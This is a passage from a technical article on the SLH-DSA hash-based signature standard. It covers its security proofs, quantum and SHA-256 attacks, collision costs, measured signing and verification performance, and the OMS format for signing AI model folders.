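Hülsing and Kudinov repaired the proof without changing the scheme. Their repair relies on WOTS+ keys in SPHINCS+ signing only tree roots and FORS public keys, which an attacker can't choose. An imaginary signer in the proof therefore knows what each WOTS+ key will sign before he fixes its public key. He takes a hash value whose preimage he doesn't know, places it at the step of the chain that the signature will reveal, and hashes forwards from there to get the public key. A forger who works backwards from that step finds the missing preimage for him.

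This works only if the forger does not notice that the signer placed a value in the middle of the chain instead of computing it from the start. The proof therefore needs one more assumption about F, called undetectability. Its term in the bound is multiplied by 16, the number of values in a chain.

Hülsing and Kudinov warned that tight proofs for these schemes are so complex that errors are easy to make and hard to spot, and they recommended checking theirs by computer. Manuel Barbosa and colleagues did so in 2024, rebuilding the proof for SPHINCS+ in the proof assistant EasyCrypt. A proof about the algorithm doesn't rule out bugs in the software. *Completing the Chain* (2026) presents the first formally verified implementation of a hash-based signature scheme with a link to a machine-checked security proof, but the scheme is XMSS, not SLH-DSA.

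The repaired proof still relies on a conjecture in the case where the forger finds an unrevealed FORS secret. The conjecture concerns decisional second-preimage resistance, which limits how well an attacker can recognise inputs that have no second preimage. The designers conjectured that having many targets gives an attacker no advantage over having one. Without the conjecture, they can prove only a bound that is weaker by a factor equal to the number of targets, nearly 2^79 for 128s. Taken literally, that bound would guarantee only that a forgery takes about 2^49 steps.

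The best known attack on the property is an ordinary search for second preimages, which extra targets don't speed up, so the gap is in what anyone can prove. *A tight security analysis of the FIPS-205 standard (SLH-DSA)* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) narrows the gap by avoiding the conjecture and counting only the targets that signatures reveal in practice. Compared with NIST's loose evaluation, it recovers up to 18 bits of security against ordinary computers and 9 against quantum computers.

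### Why Grover's algorithm is not a practical threat

Shor's algorithm doesn't work on hash functions, but a quantum computer can speed up a brute-force search. Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm starts with a superposition of all possible inputs. Each round evaluates the hash function on the whole superposition and slightly raises the probability of measuring an input with the right output. The algorithm needs roughly 2^64 rounds to find a preimage of a 16-byte value, whereas trial and error takes 2^128 hashes.

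Ordinary computers can compute 2^64 hashes because many machines can split the work. The rounds of Grover's algorithm have to run one after another on the same machine, since each starts from the state the previous one left. At a million rounds per second, which would be very fast for an error-corrected quantum computer evaluating SHA-256, the search would take about 585,000 years.

Adding quantum computers shortens the search less than proportionally. If four of them each search a quarter of the inputs, each needs half as many rounds, so four times the hardware halves the time. Finishing in one year at the same speed would take about 340 billion quantum computers. Antonov (2022) made the same point about 24-byte values in *ROUND 3 OFFICIAL COMMENT*. An attacker who has no time to run 2^96 rounds in sequence might build 2^64 quantum computers that run 2^64 rounds each, but the total work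 would then be at least 2^128 rounds.

The same limits protect AES-128, the yardstick for category 1. NIST measures the difficulty of a quantum attack by multiplying the number of quantum gates by the number of steps that must run in sequence. In NIST's *Public Comments on draft FIPS 205*, the cryptographer Anubhab Baksi and his co-authors pointed out that the draft relied on an estimate distorted by software bugs. Their best figure for a Grover search on AES-128 is about 2^157.

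Valsorda (2026), in *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers*, tells developers that "Grover does not matter" and that symmetric cryptography, which includes hash functions, will be fine. Denis (2026), who wrote the file-signing tool Minisign, goes further in *Minisign 2 is here*, writing that no known quantum algorithm can break SLH-DSA more efficiently than a classical one. This isn't strictly true, because Grover's algorithm needs fewer hash evaluations, but it fairly describes any attack that someone could carry out.

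### The attack on the category 5 sets with SHA-256

The addresses protect SLH-DSA only if the hash function treats inputs with different addresses as unrelated. In April 2022, while NIST was still evaluating SPHINCS+, Sydney Antonov showed on its public mailing list that SHA-256 doesn't always do this.

SHA-256 reads its input in 64-byte blocks. Between blocks it keeps a 32-byte state, and the state after the last block is the digest. Two inputs with different addresses lead to different states, but an attacker can search for a block to append to each so that both reach the same state. After that, the different addresses no longer matter. Finding such a pair of blocks takes about 2^128 evaluations, as for any collision on 32 bytes.

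Antonov's attack begins with t targets at different addresses. The attacker merges their states in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and continues until one state remains. From this state he searches for an ending that leads to any of the t target digests, which takes 2^256/t evaluations. The total is about

(t − 1) · 2^128 + 2^256/t

With 2^33 targets this comes to about 2^223, compared with 2^256 for a search against a single target.

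Andreas Hülsing, one of the SPHINCS+ designers, replied the next day that the attack is limited because SPHINCS+ hashes only fixed-length inputs here. The longest input, the chain ends of a WOTS+ key in the 256-bit sets, occupies 34 blocks, and each round of merging uses one block. He concluded that an attacker could save at most 33 bits. Within a day, Antonov found that merging some states in threes fits more targets into the same number of blocks, which reduced the work required to about 2^210.

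Antonov's attack broke a property that the security proof needs, but nobody knew whether it could be used to forge a signature. Perlner, Kelsey and Cooper (2022) showed in *Breaking Category Five SPHINCS+ with SHA-256* that it could. They applied Antonov's method to the WOTS+ public keys and obtained a false one-time key that can sign a very limited set of values. This key let them attach a slightly altered hypertree to the genuine one, and they could then sign any message with the altered hypertree. The forgery reduces the security of these parameter sets by about 40 bits from the intended 256.

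An attack that takes about 2^216 steps is still infeasible. It mattered because the parameter sets no longer met category 5 and the security reduction had not revealed the weakness. The reduction is valid, but it proves security only if the hash function has certain properties, and SHA-256 lacked one of them at that security level.

NIST fixed this by using SHA-512 in the category 3 and 5 sets for hashing the message, deriving R, combining tree nodes and compressing longer inputs. SHA-512 has a 64-byte state, so merging two states takes about 2^256 evaluations, which gives the attacker no advantage. The chain function F and the function that derives the secrets still use SHA-256. After the padded public seed, they take only a 22-byte address and a value of at most 32 bytes, which fit into one block, so an attacker cannot merge states there.

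The attack never affected the SHA-256 versions of 128s and 128f. They keep only 16 bytes of each SHA-256 output, so finding a preimage takes 2^128 trials, no more than merging a single pair of states. The versions with SHAKE256, a function from the SHA-3 family, were also safe because, as Antonov noted, an internal collision in SHAKE256 takes about 2^256 evaluations.

### Collisions, and one signature for two models

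SLH-DSA can use 16-byte values, even though collisions between them take only about 2^64 trials to find, because a forger can't choose the inputs inside the publisher's key and has to match a value that already exists. NIST states that even feasible collisions in the internal functions are believed not to harm the scheme's security.

Experience with older hash functions supports this. Researchers published collisions for MD5 in 2004 and for SHA-1 in 2017, but nobody has published a practical way to find preimages for either. Collisions do threaten the digests in the manifest, because an outsider may have supplied the files, so those digests need to be at least twice as long as the values inside the signature.

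There is one person who can profit from a collision in SLH-DSA, and that is the owner of the key. He chooses R himself, and the verifier can't check how he generated it. He can therefore fix R, write many variants of two manifests, one for a clean model and one for a model with a backdoor, and hash them all until a variant of one has the same digest as a variant of the other. A single signature then fits both. The digests only have to agree in the h + ka bits that the scheme uses, where h is the height of the hypertree, k the number of FORS trees and a their height. The search takes about 2^((h+ka)/2) hashes:

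| Parameter set | Bits used (h + ka) | Hashes to find a collision | Strength the set is meant to have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128s | 63 + 168 = 231 | 2^115.5 | 2^128 |
| 128f | 66 + 198 = 264 | 2^132 | 2^128 |
| 192s | 63 + 238 = 301 | 2^150.5 | 2^192 |
| 192f | 66 + 264 = 330 | 2^165 | 2^192 |
| 256s | 64 + 308 = 372 | 2^186 | 2^256 |
| 256f | 68 + 315 = 383 | 2^191.5 | 2^256 |

Only 128f reaches its own security category. In its SHA-2 version, finding a collision in the SHA-256 step that first compresses the message takes slightly less work, at 2^128, but that is still enough to meet the category.

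A scheme has message-bound signatures if nobody, including the key's owner, can make one signature that is valid for two different messages. EUF-CMA doesn't require this property, because the owner is entitled to sign any message. The property doesn't matter to a user who only wants to know that a model came from the publisher, and it doesn't prevent a dishonest publisher from signing a backdoored model.

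The property matters when the signature is evidence against the publisher. Suppose a company has to commit to a model before a regulator evaluates it, so it deposits only the signature and keeps the manifest confidential until later. If the company had a collision between the manifests of two models, it could submit the clean model for evaluation, release the other one, and truthfully say that the deposited signature verifies for the released files. After an incident, a publisher could also use a collision to claim that it had released the other model.

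This is a theoretical concern at present. In 2025 all the world's Bitcoin miners computed around 10^21 hashes per second, and at that rate 2^115.5 hashes would take nearly two million years. Anyone who wants a wider margin can record the manifest's SHA-256 digest next to the signature, which raises the work required to at least 2^128 hashes. NIST suggests choosing a parameter set with this work in mind or applying the BUFF transformation, which adds a hash of the public key and the message to the signature. ML-DSA has the property without modification.

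### SHA-2 and SHA-3 after the AI results of 2026

Attacks on SHA-2 have advanced slowly. Cryptanalysts measure progress by attacking versions of a hash function with fewer steps. SHA-256 has 64 steps, and in 2024 Yingxin Li and colleagues produced the first practical collision for a 31-step version. Preimages matter more for SLH-DSA and are harder to find than collisions. An attack that Dmitry Khovratovich and colleagues published in 2012 finds preimages for a 45-step version, but it takes 2^255.5 evaluations, barely fewer than the 2^256 needed for trial and error.

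SHA-3 has a larger security margin than SHA-2. Practical collision attacks on SHAKE128, a close relative of the SHAKE256 used in SLH-DSA, reach 5 of its 24 rounds. Padmos (2025) recalled on NIST's post-quantum mailing list that a very large security margin was an important reason for choosing Keccak, the design behind SHA-3. Valsorda wrote in his October recommendations that SHA-2 "is still fine" and that SHA-3 is therefore unnecessary, though not wrong.

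These recommendations predate the warning of December 2026, and AI has since given cryptographers reason to be less sure of older judgements. But no AI result announced by early December breaks full SHA-2 or SHA-3, and Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses they found don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include SLH-DSA. That statement would be hard to defend if either company had a faster way to find SHA-256 preimages.

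Denis notes that AI is speeding up the analysis of post-quantum signature schemes and could reveal that some are much weaker than people thought. He chose SLH-DSA for the new version of his tool, Minisign, partly because he considers it "likely to hold up very well against AI, too".

There are reasons to share that forecast. RSA, elliptic curves and lattices need mathematical structure that lets the holder of the private key do something others can't, and an attacker can try to exploit that structure. A hash function has no private key, so its designers were free to avoid any structure that would help someone invert it. A general method for finding preimages would also damage the alternatives to SLH-DSA, because the manifest depends on a hash function whichever algorithm signs it, and ML-DSA uses SHAKE internally.

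### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI released a machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic posted another. This AI result sounds as though it should threaten every hash function. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether N variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cN) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. The refutations give algorithms whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of N.

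An attacker can express inverting a hash function as a 3-SAT problem. For SHA-256, the attacker writes the function as a circuit of logic gates, assigns a variable to each unknown input bit and each gate, and adds conditions that describe the gates and fix the output, so that any solution contains a preimage.

The translation makes the problem much larger, though. The circuit for one block of SHA-256 has more than 100,000 gates, so N is over 100,000. Trial and error only has to search the 128 unknown bits of a 16-byte secret, because those bits determine the values of all the gates. The new kind of algorithm would be faster only if its exponent were below 128 when N is 100,000. An exponent of N/log₂N would satisfy the theorem, but for that N it is about 6,000. Even √N, a far greater improvement than the theorem requires, would be 316.

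The refutation therefore doesn't make SHA-256 easier to invert. It concerns problems that grow without limit, while SHA-256 has a fixed size, and NIST bases its security estimates on the best known attacks, not on the hypothesis. The refutation does remove one general reason to believe that large search problems have no shortcuts, and later algorithms may work better on circuits like this one. If one became fast enough to invert SHA-256, switching to lattice-based signatures might not help, because an attacker can also write ML-DSA signature verification as a circuit and search for an input that passes.

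## Working out the cost of signing and verifying

The parameter set fixes both the size of an SLH-DSA signature and the number of hash calls it takes to make one, so anyone can work out the costs on paper. The calculation needs six numbers:

| Symbol | Meaning | 128s | 128f |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | bytes in each hash value | 16 | 16 |
| k | number of FORS trees | 14 | 33 |
| a | height of each FORS tree | 12 | 6 |
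| d | layers of XMSS trees | 7 | 22 |
| h′ | height of each XMSS tree | 9 | 3 |
| len | chains in each WOTS+ key | 35 | 35 |

The total height of the hypertree, h, is d × h′, which is 63 for 128s and 66 for 128f.

### The size of a signature

Every part of a signature consists of n-byte values. The randomizer R is one value, each FORS tree contributes 1 + a, and each layer of the hypertree contributes len + h′. Since the paths in all d layers together contain h values, the size in bytes is

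n(1 + k(1 + a) + h + d·len)

For 128s this gives:

| Part | Number of values | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 16 |
| FORS secrets and paths | 14 × 13 = 182 | 2,912 |
| WOTS+ chain values | 7 × 35 = 245 | 3,920 |
| Paths in the XMSS trees | 63 | 1,008 |
| Total | 491 | 7,856 |

The last two parts form the hypertree signature, which is 4,928 bytes long. WOTS+ chain values make up half of the whole signature, compared with 72% in 128f.

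Signatures grow quickly with the security category because a larger n makes each hash value longer, and a WOTS+ key needs more chains to sign longer values (len = 2n + 3). One WOTS+ signature takes 35 × 16 = 560 bytes in the 128-bit sets and 67 × 32 = 2,144 bytes in the 256-bit sets.

### Counting the hash calls

Most of the signer's work is generating WOTS+ keys. In 128s, each key takes 561 hash calls: 35 to derive the secrets, 35 × 15 = 525 to run the chains to their ends, and one to compress the ends into a public key. An XMSS tree has 512 of these keys, which take 287,232 calls, and hashing them in pairs up to the root takes another 511. One tree therefore takes 287,743 calls, and all seven take 2,014,201.

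The WOTS+ signatures themselves add nothing to this, because the signer can copy the values he needs as he runs the chains.

FORS takes fewer hash calls because each leaf needs only two, one to derive a secret and one to hash it. Each tree has 4,096 leaves, and joining them takes another 4,095 calls, for a total of 12,287 per tree. The 14 trees together take 14 × 12,287 = 172,018 calls.

Three calls remain: one for R, one for the message digest and one to combine the 14 FORS roots. The total is 2,186,222, exactly the figure that NIST's Quynh Dang gives for 128s (as Dang (2025), in *Smaller SLH-DSA*, sets out alongside counts for 192s and 256s). In general, a signature takes

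d(2^h′ · (16·len + 2) − 1) + k(3 · 2^a − 1) + 3

hash calls. The same formula also reproduces Dang's totals for 192s and 256s:

| Parameter set | Hypertree | FORS | Total to sign | Total to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128s | 2,014,201 | 172,018 | 2,186,222 | 2,214 |
| 128f | 98,890 | 6,303 | 105,196 | 6,481 |
| 192s | 2,931,705 | 835,567 | 3,767,275 | 3,183 |
| 192f | 143,946 | 25,311 | 169,260 | 9,363 |
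| 256s | 2,199,544 | 1,081,322 | 3,280,869 | 4,692 |
| 256f | 292,111 | 53,725 | 345,839 | 9,549 |

Surprisingly, 256s needs fewer calls than 192s. It has eight layers of height 8, while 192s has seven of height 9, so the signer generates half as many keys for each tree.

The count treats all hash calls as equal, which is nearly true. In 128s with SHA-256, the padded public seed fills the first 64-byte block, and the rest of the input to a chain step or a tree node fits into one more block. Compressing 35 chain ends takes ten blocks after the seed, but the signer does that only 3,584 times, so it adds about 1.5% to the work. The calls for R and the message digest take longer for a longer manifest, but at 20 kilobytes each takes only a little over 300 blocks, which is negligible beside two million.

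Generating a key pair requires only the top tree, so it costs 287,743 calls for 128s and 4,495 for 128f.

### Exchanging size for time

The "s" and "f" sets differ mainly in how they divide the hypertree into layers. Every additional layer adds another WOTS+ signature of 560 bytes. Every additional level in a tree doubles the number of keys that the signer has to generate in it. The following figures are for a hypertree of 63 levels with 16-byte values:

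| Layers | Height of each tree | Hypertree signature (bytes) | Hash calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 3 | 12,768 | 94,395 |
| 9 | 7 | 6,048 | 647,415 |
| 7 | 9 | 4,928 | 2,014,201 |
| 3 | 21 | 2,688 | 3,535,798,269 |

Going from 21 layers to nine removes more than half the bytes but takes about seven times the work. Going from seven to three removes another 2,240 bytes but multiplies the work by more than 1,700. The 128s set uses seven layers, shortly before the work becomes unreasonable for ordinary use. The limited-signature sets go further, because a key that makes few signatures needs only a much smaller hypertree.

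FORS has a similar tradeoff between size and hashing. The 33 short trees in 128f take 3,696 bytes and 6,303 hash calls, while the 14 taller trees in 128s take 2,912 bytes and 172,018 hash calls. With the hypertree included, a 128f signature is 17,088 bytes, 2.2 times the size of a 128s signature, but needs a twentieth of the hash calls.

The designers could also have used longer chains. If each chain signed eight bits instead of four, a WOTS+ key would need only 18 chains, and a 128s signature would be 1,904 bytes shorter. But each chain would then have 255 steps, so generating a key would take 4,609 calls instead of 561. Verification would slow down by a similar factor for every user. NIST kept four bits per chain in all 12 parameter sets.

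### Why verification takes so few calls

The verifier follows one path through each tree instead of generating it. In 128s, each FORS tree takes one call for the revealed secret and 12 for its path, so the 14 trees take 182 calls. In each XMSS layer, the 35 unfinished chains have seven or eight steps left on average. Dang's total corresponds to eight, which makes 280 calls for the chains, one to compress their ends and nine for the path. That is 290 calls per layer, whereas the signer makes 287,743. With one call for the message digest and one to combine the FORS roots, verification takes

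7 × 290 + 182 + 2 = 2,214 calls

Verification time depends largely on the number of layers, so the parameter sets with fast signing, which have more layers, are slower to verify. 128f has 22 layers and needs about 6,500 hash calls to verify a signature, nearly three times as many as 128s. 128s is the better choice for a model release because its signatures are smaller and faster to verify, and a publisher signs a release once while thousands of users may verify it.

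Published measurements agree well with these counts. wolfSSL, a company that makes a cryptographic library for embedded devices, reports verification times of 2.5 milliseconds for 128s, 7.8 for 128f, 3.9 for 192s and 5.6 for 256s in its *LMS versus XMSS versus SLH-DSA performance data*. Both 192f and 256f take 11.4 milliseconds, which fits their nearly equal call counts. An elliptic-curve signature (ECDSA with P-256) takes 2.1 milliseconds in the same test, so verifying with 128s is only 17% slower.

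### Measured times beside other schemes

In *Energy Consumption of Post-Quantum Cryptography on Constrained and General-Purpose Architectures*, Gillot, Buchanan and Tehrani (2026) timed signatures with OpenSSL 3.5, the open-source library that many servers and operating systems use. They signed a 19.6-kilobyte text file, about the size of a manifest with a couple of hundred entries. On their fastest machine overall, a 2024 ThinkPad laptop with an AMD Ryzen 5 PRO 8640HS processor, signing took 194.5 milliseconds with 128s and 12.9 milliseconds with 128f.

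These times include starting the OpenSSL program and loading the key. ECDSA signing needs only a small fraction of a millisecond, yet it took 3.6 milliseconds in the same test, so nearly all of that was overhead. Subtracting this overhead leaves 190.9 milliseconds for 128s and 9.3 for 128f, a ratio of 20.5, close to the 20.8 expected from the hash counts. The same subtraction gives ratios between 20.5 and 20.8 on an Intel laptop, an Apple M1 and a Raspberry Pi 4, so hash calls account for almost all of the signing time.

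On the AMD laptop, one call with SHA-256 takes about 87 nanoseconds. As a further check, the 287,743 calls in 128s key generation should take 25 milliseconds at this speed, and the measured time without the overhead is 26 milliseconds.

The table below compares the schemes on this laptop. The signing times for 128s, 128f and ML-DSA-44 and the verifying time for ML-DSA-44 are measurements with the overhead subtracted. A "≈" marks an estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of hash calls by 87 nanoseconds.

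| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signing (ms) | Verifying (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | under 1 | under 1 |
| FN-DSA-512 | 897 | 666 | about 1 or less | under 1 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | about 1 | under 1 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | about 1 | under 1 |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 191 | ≈0.2 |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128f | 32 | 17,088 | 9.3 | ≈0.6 |
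| SLH-DSA-SHA2-192s | 48 | 16,224 | ≈330 | ≈0.3 |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-192f | 48 | 35,664 | ≈15 | ≈0.8 |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-256s | 64 | 29,792 | ≈290 | ≈0.4 |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-256f | 64 | 49,856 | ≈30 | ≈0.8 |

The estimates for the 192-bit and 256-bit sets are somewhat low because those sets use SHA-512 for tree nodes, and this processor has no SHA-512 instructions. The entries written in words give only the order of magnitude on a current laptop. The FN-DSA-512 sizes are those of Falcon-512, which NIST is using as the basis for the standard.

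The lattice schemes differ in signing speed. *HERO-Sign* (Zhou and Wang, 2025) cites results for the Arm Cortex-A72, the processor design in the Raspberry Pi 4. On it, signing with 256f takes about 259 times as long as with Dilithium-2, the forerunner of ML-DSA-44, and about 18 times as long as with Falcon-512. By these figures, Falcon-512 takes about 14 times as long to sign as Dilithium-2.

Verification times differ too little between the schemes for someone checking a single model to notice. The complete OpenSSL command on the AMD laptop took 3.3 milliseconds for ECDSA, 3.7 for ML-DSA-44, 3.8 for 128s and 4.0 for 128f.

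The public key and signature often travel together, for example when a bundle includes a certificate. Together they take 3,732 bytes for ML-DSA-44 and 7,888 for 128s, a smaller gap than between the signatures alone. ML-DSA-87 takes 7,219 bytes, nearly as many as 128s, but it is designed for a higher security category.

### SHA instructions, and SHA-2 against SHAKE

Many processors have special instructions for SHA-256. The AMD laptop and the Apple M1 have them, but the Intel Core i7-8550U in the 2017 ThinkPad that Gillot and colleagues also tested does not, and neither do their Raspberry Pi boards. They measured one set with SHA-256 (128s) and one with SHAKE256 (192s) on each machine. Subtracting the overhead and dividing by the number of hash calls gives the time for a single call:

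| Processor | SHA-256 instructions | SHA-256 call (ns) | SHAKE256 call (ns) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Ryzen 5 PRO 8640HS | yes | 87 | 261 | 3.0 |
| Apple M1 | yes | 93 | 258 | 2.8 |
| Intel Core i7-8550U | no | 375 | 427 | 1.1 |
| Raspberry Pi 4 (64-bit) | no | 1,040 | 1,170 | 1.1 |
| Raspberry Pi 2 v1.2 (64-bit) | no | 3,350 | 3,120 | 0.9 |
| Raspberry Pi 2 v1.1 (32-bit) | no | 7,140 | 15,300 | 2.1 |

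The Intel processor takes 4.3 times as long as the AMD one for a SHA-256 call but only 1.6 times as long for a SHAKE256 call. The SHAKE256 ratio reflects the newer machine's greater general speed, so the SHA instructions probably account for the remaining factor of about 2.6 in the SHA-256 ratio.

On 64-bit machines without these instructions, the two hash functions run at nearly the same speed. With them, SHA-256 is about three times as fast, so a publisher who signs on a recent laptop or server has good reason to choose a SHA-2 parameter set. The SHAKE version of 128s would take almost 0.6 seconds to sign on the AMD laptop, which is still short enough for someone who prefers SHA-3's larger security margin.

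Software can also save work in the SHA-2 parameter sets, because nearly every hash call within a key pair starts with the same block, the padded public seed. A program can process that block once, store the resulting state and start each later call from there. Most calls then have one block left to process instead of two.

### Vector units and several cores

The hash calls in a signature depend on each other very little. The steps of a chain have to run in order, but the signer can compute all 35 chains of a key, all 512 keys of a tree and all seven trees at the same time. The signer can build the trees together because the message digest determines which ones are needed, and a tree's root does not depend on the message. With unlimited processors, the signer could build every 128s tree in the time of 26 successive hash calls: one to derive a secret, 15 along the chain, one to compress the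 key and nine to reach the root of the tree.

A single core can compute several hashes at once using vector instructions, each of which operates on several numbers. AVX2, a vector extension on most Intel and AMD processors, uses 256-bit registers. SHA-256 works on 32-bit words, so each register can hold one word from each of eight separate hashes. SHAKE256 works on 64-bit words, so each register has room for only four.

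The effect appears in results from SUPERCOP, a public suite of cryptographic benchmarks, which tested AVX2 code for both versions of 128f on the same AMD Zen 4 processor. The SHA-256 version took 38.8 million cycles (*Test results for amd64, hertz, crypto_sign/sphincsf128sha256simple*, 2026). The SHAKE version took 74.3 million, 1.9 times as many (*Test results for amd64, hertz, crypto_sign/sphincsf128shake256simple*, 2025).

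The often-quoted time of 0.2 seconds for a 128s signature comes from the SPHINCS+ designers' vector code on a 3.1 GHz Intel Haswell processor, a 2013 design. OpenSSL 3.5 takes almost the same time on a laptop made eleven years later, even with SHA instructions, because it computes the hashes one at a time. A publisher who finds signing too slow might therefore gain more from switching libraries than from buying a new machine.

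Extra cores can also speed up signing. If seven cores each build one XMSS tree and an eighth handles FORS, the longest job is 287,743 calls, so signing could be up to 7.6 times as fast. A signer with a single core can save 13% of the calls by storing the top tree, which is the same for every signature under a key. Its nodes aren't secret, so storing them doesn't put the key at risk.

### Graphics processors and dedicated hardware

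A graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of small cores, which suits a task with many independent parts. Zhou and Wang assign each WOTS+ key in a 128f signature to its own thread, for a total of 176 threads across the 22 trees. FORS has 2,112 leaves, more than the 1,024 threads allowed in one GPU block.

Zhou and Wang analysed an earlier GPU program in which FORS took 1.89 milliseconds and the XMSS trees took 6.57, although FORS makes only 6% of the hash calls in 128f. The program processed one FORS tree at a time, and each tree was too small to use the GPU fully. It also left the GPU idle for 2.27 milliseconds between steps. Zhou and Wang's own program processes several FORS trees together and schedules the steps in advance to reduce this idle time. On an Nvidia RTX 4090, it signs 1.28 to 3.13 times as many messages per second with 128f as earlier GPU programs.

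That gain applies to throughput on large batches of messages. It would help a service that signs millions of small files, but a model publisher usually signs one manifest per release. Moving the signing key onto a GPU to save a fraction of a second would also give the publisher another device to protect.

Dedicated circuits matter more for small devices, including the security chips that hold signing keys. *Comparative Performance Analysis of NIST PQC Standards* (2026) describes ordinary software signing with SPHINCS+ as "prohibitively slow on low-power microcontrollers". *Accelerating SLH-DSA* presents SLotH, a prototype that pairs a small processor core with circuits for SHA-2 and SHAKE. The circuits handle the padding and the repeated steps of the hash chains, so the processor does not have to prepare every hash call.

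With SHAKE, SLotH runs up to 300 times as fast as a microcontroller without hashing circuits. It makes a 128f signature in 4,903,978 cycles, or about 47 cycles per hash call. SHAKE256 has 24 rounds, so a circuit that computes one round per cycle would need at least 24 cycles per call, which leaves limited room for improvement without adding more circuits. At 100 MHz, a modest speed for a security chip, signing would take about 49 milliseconds.

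### Energy use on Raspberry Pi boards

Gillot and colleagues also measured the energy cost of signatures on seven Raspberry Pi boards, small computers that often serve as stand-ins for embedded devices. They connected a USB power meter between each board and its power supply and took 50 readings per second, first with the board idle and then while it signed repeatedly. The energy per signature is the increase in power multiplied by the time that one signature takes. The table gives the results in joules for five of the boards:

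| Board | ECDSA P-256 | ML-DSA-44 | 128f, SHA-2 | 128s, SHA-2 | 192s, SHAKE | Seconds for 128s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi 4 (64-bit) | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.17 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Pi 2 v1.2 (64-bit) | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.21 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| Pi 2 v1.1 (32-bit) | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.27 | 5.1 | 19.7 | 15.7 |
| Pi Zero (32-bit) | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.38 | 7.2 | 24.8 | 19.7 |
| Pi 1 (32-bit) | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.28 | 5.1 | 18.8 | 27.2 |

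On the Pi 4, signing with 128s takes about 160 times as much energy as signing with ML-DSA-44. It still takes only 3.2 joules, which a 10-watt lamp uses in about a third of a second.

Faster boards use less energy per signature even though they draw more power. The Pi 4 draws an extra 1.4 watts while signing with 128s and the Pi 1 only 0.19 watts, but the Pi 4 signs almost twelve times as fast. When someone turns on a board just to sign, idle power should be included too, which widens the gap. The total is then about 7 joules per signature on the Pi 4 and 67 on the Pi 1.

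Gillot and colleagues conclude that 32-bit devices should not be considered for SLH-DSA, because the 32-bit version of the Pi 2 needs 243% more energy than the 64-bit version when running 192s with SHAKE. They attribute the difference to the number of hashes in SLH-DSA. But for 128s with SHA-2, which also makes millions of hash calls, they measured a difference of only 29%. A more likely cause is SHAKE's use of 64-bit words, which a 32-bit processor has to handle in two halves. The results are therefore a good reason to avoid SHAKE on 32-bit devices, but a much weaker reason to avoid SLH-DSA altogether.

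Verification takes little time or energy on every board. On the Pi 4, verifying a 128s signature takes 0.015 joules, compared with 0.014 for ML-DSA-44 and 0.013 for ECDSA, and most of that energy is used to start OpenSSL. Even the Pi Zero verifies a 128s signature in 80 milliseconds. Gillot and colleagues therefore consider SLH-DSA practical for firmware, which a manufacturer signs rarely and many small devices verify. The same reasoning applies to a publisher releasing a model for such devices, because the publisher can sign it on a faster machine and the boards only have to verify the signature.

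## Preparing a model for signing and finding where the time goes

A large model is a folder of files, and the weights alone usually fill several because model hosts limit file sizes. Hugging Face recommends files of around 20 gigabytes and rejects any over 50, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). A signature algorithm signs a single message, so the publisher first has to turn the folder into a single message.

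### One manifest for the whole folder

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for signing AI models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented it for the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The signing program computes a digest of every file, lists the paths and digests in a manifest, and signs the manifest. It stores the result in a separate file, the signature bundle, and leaves the model's files unchanged.

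The bundle has three nested layers:

| Layer | What it adds |
|---|---|
| in-toto statement | the manifest, in a standard format for claims about software |
| DSSE envelope | the signature on the statement |
| Sigstore bundle | what a user needs to check the signature: a public key, a chain of certificates, or a certificate with proof of an entry in a public log |

The outer layer uses a format from Sigstore, an open-source software-signing project that also maintains the main OMS tool. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the user's software first verifies the signature, then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. In Red Hat's demonstration with one of IBM's Granite models, deleting the configuration file makes verification fail, even though every remaining file is genuine. An extra file also causes a failure unless the user turns on an option,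 listed in Sigstore's *Releases*, to ignore files not in the manifest. That option is risky for models whose folders contain code, because an attacker could add a script that the loading program runs.

Red Hat compares the manifest with two older methods. A publisher could pack the model into one archive and sign that, as Linux distributors do with installation images, but a user who needs only the tokenizer would have to download and hash the whole archive. Signing each file separately avoids this, but an attacker could combine the weights of one release with the configuration of another, and every signature would verify. A manifest records which files belong together and lets users check only the ones they need. If the publisher changes one file, it has to sign a new manifest but can reuse the digests of the other files.

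Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used the OMS format to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a signed version of Llama 3.1 listed at 131.43 GB. If the catalogue counts 2^30 bytes to the gigabyte, that is 141 billion bytes, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each.

### Why signing the weights directly is awkward

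A publisher could skip the manifest, join the files into a single 140-gigabyte message and sign it with pure SLH-DSA, the version that signs a message directly. The signer would have to read the whole message twice. The first pass produces the randomizer R, and the second, which can't start without R, produces the message digest.

Reading the data twice is especially slow if the private key is in a separate security module. A module with too little memory to store the message between passes must receive it twice. For 140 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, that takes about 37 minutes instead of 19. NIST acknowledges that signing large messages this way may be infeasible for some modules. A verifier needs only one pass because R is in the signature. ML-DSA also needs only one pass to sign, because it first reduces the message to a 64-byte value and derives its randomness from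 that.

For large messages, NIST defines a pre-hash version called HashSLH-DSA. The signer hashes the content with an ordinary hash function and signs a short message made from the result:

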